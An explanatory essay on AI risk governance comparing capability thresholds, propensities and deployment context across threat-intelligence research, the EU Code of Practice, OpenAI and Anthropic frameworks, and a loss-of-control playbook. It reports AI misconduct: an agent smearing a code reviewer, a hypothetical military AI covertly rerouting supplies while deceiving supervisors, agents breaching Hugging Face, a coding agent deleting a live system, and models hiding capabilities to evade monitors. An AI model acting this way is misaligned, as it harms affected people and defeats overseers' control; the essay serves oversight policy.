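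Circumstances change after release, too. Suppose a developer tests a model as a customer-service assistant in March, and a bank connects the model to its payment system in June. The model's behavior with customers is weak evidence of how it will handle the bank's money. But if the developer also measured what the model could do with a payment system, that result still holds in June.

The closest parallel with the military argument is that a user can give a model a new goal in seconds, whereas a large gain in capability usually takes further training. The parallel is imperfect, because better tools and prompts can make a system more capable without training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its own safety case.

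### When analysts can't read an adversary's goals

Organisations that defend themselves against hackers do study motives, through *threat intelligence*, the practice of working out who might attack, why and how. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigation and AI safety for *Signals in the Noise*, which examines whether threat intelligence methods could detect AI systems operating outside human control.

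Researchers found that risk assessment assumes an analyst can work out attackers' goals from their ideology, finances, political allegiance or past operations. One interviewee pointed out that even when a Russian-backed group is unfamiliar, analysts can draw on decades of writing about what Russia wants. They would have no such background for an escaped AI agent, which the interviewee compared to an alien invasion.

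Several interviewees discussed an agent instructed to get its code accepted. When a reviewer rejected the code, the agent tried to damage the reviewer's reputation. This made some sense as a means to its goal, but an analyst looking for a motive such as a grudge or a payment would not have found one.

Bollinger and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating on what outsiders can observe. They adapt the Diamond Model, an existing method that describes an attack by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. Analysts can use it even when they know little about the adversary's intent. Warning signs include unexpected connections to outside servers, far more work than a task requires, and very sophisticated methods used for a trivial aim.

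Unreadable goals are less of a problem in the second of their two threat models, which they call institutional compromise. In their example, a defence ministry gives an AI system control over military supplies. Everyone knows its official goal and which databases it can use. Over six months it reroutes supplies and changes contracts in ways that commanders don't intend, while giving explanations that satisfy its supervisors. Analysts can investigate this with ordinary evidence such as procurement records. Bollinger and colleagues consider it the more urgent of the two threats because it requires only capabilities that AI systems already have.

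The security incidents of July 2026, a month after the paper appeared, suggest that knowing an agent's goal isn't enough either. The testers set the goal themselves but did not foresee that the agents would attack outsiders to reach it. The paper's proposals also remain largely untested. For example, its list of behavioural warning signs is based on theory and the judgement of three interviewees, who all acknowledged that there was no well-documented attack by a fully autonomous AI to check it against.

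### Three sources of risk in the European Code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code treats capability, propensity and context as separate sources of risk:

| Source of risk | Number of entries | Examples |
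|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Cyberattacks, long-term planning, evading human oversight |
| Propensities | 10 | Misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, colluding with other AI systems |
| Affordances and other context | 13 | Access to tools, level of human oversight, number of users |

The third group also includes the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model, so the Code covers the goals of users as well as those of the AI.

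However, the Code gives capability a larger role than the other two sources. Companies that sign it must define tiers of risk by capability, and may also include propensities. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached, and the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. Capability suits this planning because it has mostly risen from one generation of models to the next. Harmful behaviour has risen with some new versions and fallen with others, so a forecast of it would be little more than a guess.

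Motivation and context matter more once testing begins. Testers have to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as a plausible attacker could, using tools similar to those customers will use. The company then has to estimate the probability and severity of each harm and leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the tests, the tests missed something, or someone bypasses the safeguards. It may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

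The text of the Code had not changed by September 2026. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

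*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. These questions concern what models have done as well as what they can do. The newsletter also summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, which they urge the EU to learn to verify.

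Even careful tests can cover too few contexts. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have mostly assessed biological risk for standard releases to outside customers. They have paid less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, which give approved users access that others do not get. The same capability may pose different risks in the two settings.

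### What a threshold triggers at OpenAI

On 1 September 2026, a model reached the Critical level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that in cybersecurity this means the model, Astra, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them in a wide range of well-defended systems, with the right tools and access but without human direction along the way. The threshold therefore measures what the model could do if somebody gave it a goal and the means to pursue it, so Astra would still be Critical on a disconnected computer with no task.

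Reaching the capability threshold triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI separately discusses protection against people who would use Astra for attacks, and alignment and monitoring, which concern the model's own behaviour. The capability determines how much caution is needed, and OpenAI then has to consider propensity, meaning whether users or the model itself might misuse that capability.

The precautions also vary with context. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes keeping models in sealed-off computer environments during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when its staff start to use them, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

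OpenAI had decided by August to rewrite the framework, as that title indicates. When its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Either the formal assessment came too late or a model can do this kind of harm below the threshold. Either way, the company needed safeguards that applied before a model crossed the threshold.

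Anthropic arranges its argument about misalignment in a similar order in its August 2026 report. It first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argues that harm from misalignment it knows about would be low and that severe, pervasive misalignment it has missed is very unlikely. Finally, it argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, though it calls this only "somewhat likely" for pervasive misalignment it has missed.

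Several layers of argument are safer than one, but they add less safety if the same thing can defeat them all. Suppose each of three layers has a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But a model that can hide its capabilities may also be good at passing alignment tests and avoiding monitors. If the first layer's failure raised each of the others' chance of failing to 50%, the chance that all three fail would be 2.5%, or 25 times as high.

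OpenAI has also proposed a stronger measure than a threshold that triggers safeguards. *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would apply no matter how well the system behaved.

### Controlling access when nobody agrees on thresholds

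Stix and colleagues agree that rules based on capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but do not think policymakers can yet use them against loss of control. Researchers disagree about which capabilities a system would need to escape control, and even about whether it would have to be able to copy itself. They also do not know how much of each capability is too much. Two capabilities could also be dangerous together even when each is below its own threshold.

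In 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research, which it has since updated, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's was that a model had been used to accelerate AI development and that progress had become substantially faster as a result. A company can test for the capability in Anthropic's threshold before it uses a model, but it can confirm the impact in Google DeepMind's only after it has happened.

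The Loss of Control Playbook, by Stix and colleagues, has organisations examine an AI system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. An organisation first asks whether a failure would be especially serious, as it could be in critical infrastructure, military operations or AI research, and whether it could spread to connected systems. The playbook would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever their benefits.

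The organisation then asks whether the task requires each affordance and what else the system could do with it. An agent that summarises complaints on social media needs access to the site and permission to read posts, but not to publish them. The ability to create cloud accounts and manage passwords deserves more suspicion, because an agent could use it to give itself further access.

These checks don't require anyone to know what the system wants or exactly how capable it is. They also limit the damage from ordinary malfunctions, which Stix and colleagues expect to continue even if developers solve alignment. But companies and governments will be under pressure to relax restrictions that make a system less useful, and a much more capable system might get round them. So an organisation can start using the method without agreeing on a capability threshold, but the method probably stops working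 at some unknown level of capability.

### The locksmith and the cleaner

Critics can object that capability thresholds include capable systems that are unlikely to do harm and miss less capable ones that are dangerous because they are careless and have access. A town would have the same two problems if it tried to prevent burglary by registering everyone with the skill to open a safe, because the register would include honest locksmiths and miss a careless cleaner who has the key.

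A capable model may be harmless. One that finds security flaws can help the people who repair them, and a well-behaved one may need little supervision. Europe's initial filter is also crude, since the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected its duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned in a statement published with the chapter that hundreds of models could pass the limit within a few years.

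Defenders can reply that crossing a threshold usually leads to scrutiny and safeguards, not a ban. The drafters asked the Commission to update the limit, consider measures related to capability, and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. The European Commission text also exempts a model from some duties, such as outside testing, if it is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. But a model doesn't qualify if it scores meaningfully higher on capability tests, so a much more capable model can't earn the exemption by behaving better. This is reasonable as long as nobody can reliably distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only in tests, though it is frustrating for a developer whose model really is safer.

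A weak system can cause harm if it has wide access. In December 2025, according to Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. Deleting a system takes little skill, so a threshold designed to detect exceptional hacking ability would not have prevented the outage.

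Defenders of these thresholds reply that they are meant to prevent catastrophes, and a 13-hour outage isn't one. People can usually notice and reverse a weak system's mistakes. The European Code also requires developers to consider the tools and software that customers can be expected to connect. This argument is persuasive for an office assistant, but less so for a system that runs part of a power grid, where a simple mistake could do lasting damage before anyone intervened.

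A developer also can't foresee everything its customers will connect to a model. The AI Act has separate rules for organisations that use AI in high-risk settings, but the rule requiring some of them to assess the effects on fundamental rights applies only from December 2027. Stix and colleagues' checks suit such cases better than a capability threshold does, because a customer such as a power company can carry them out itself before it connects the model to anything.
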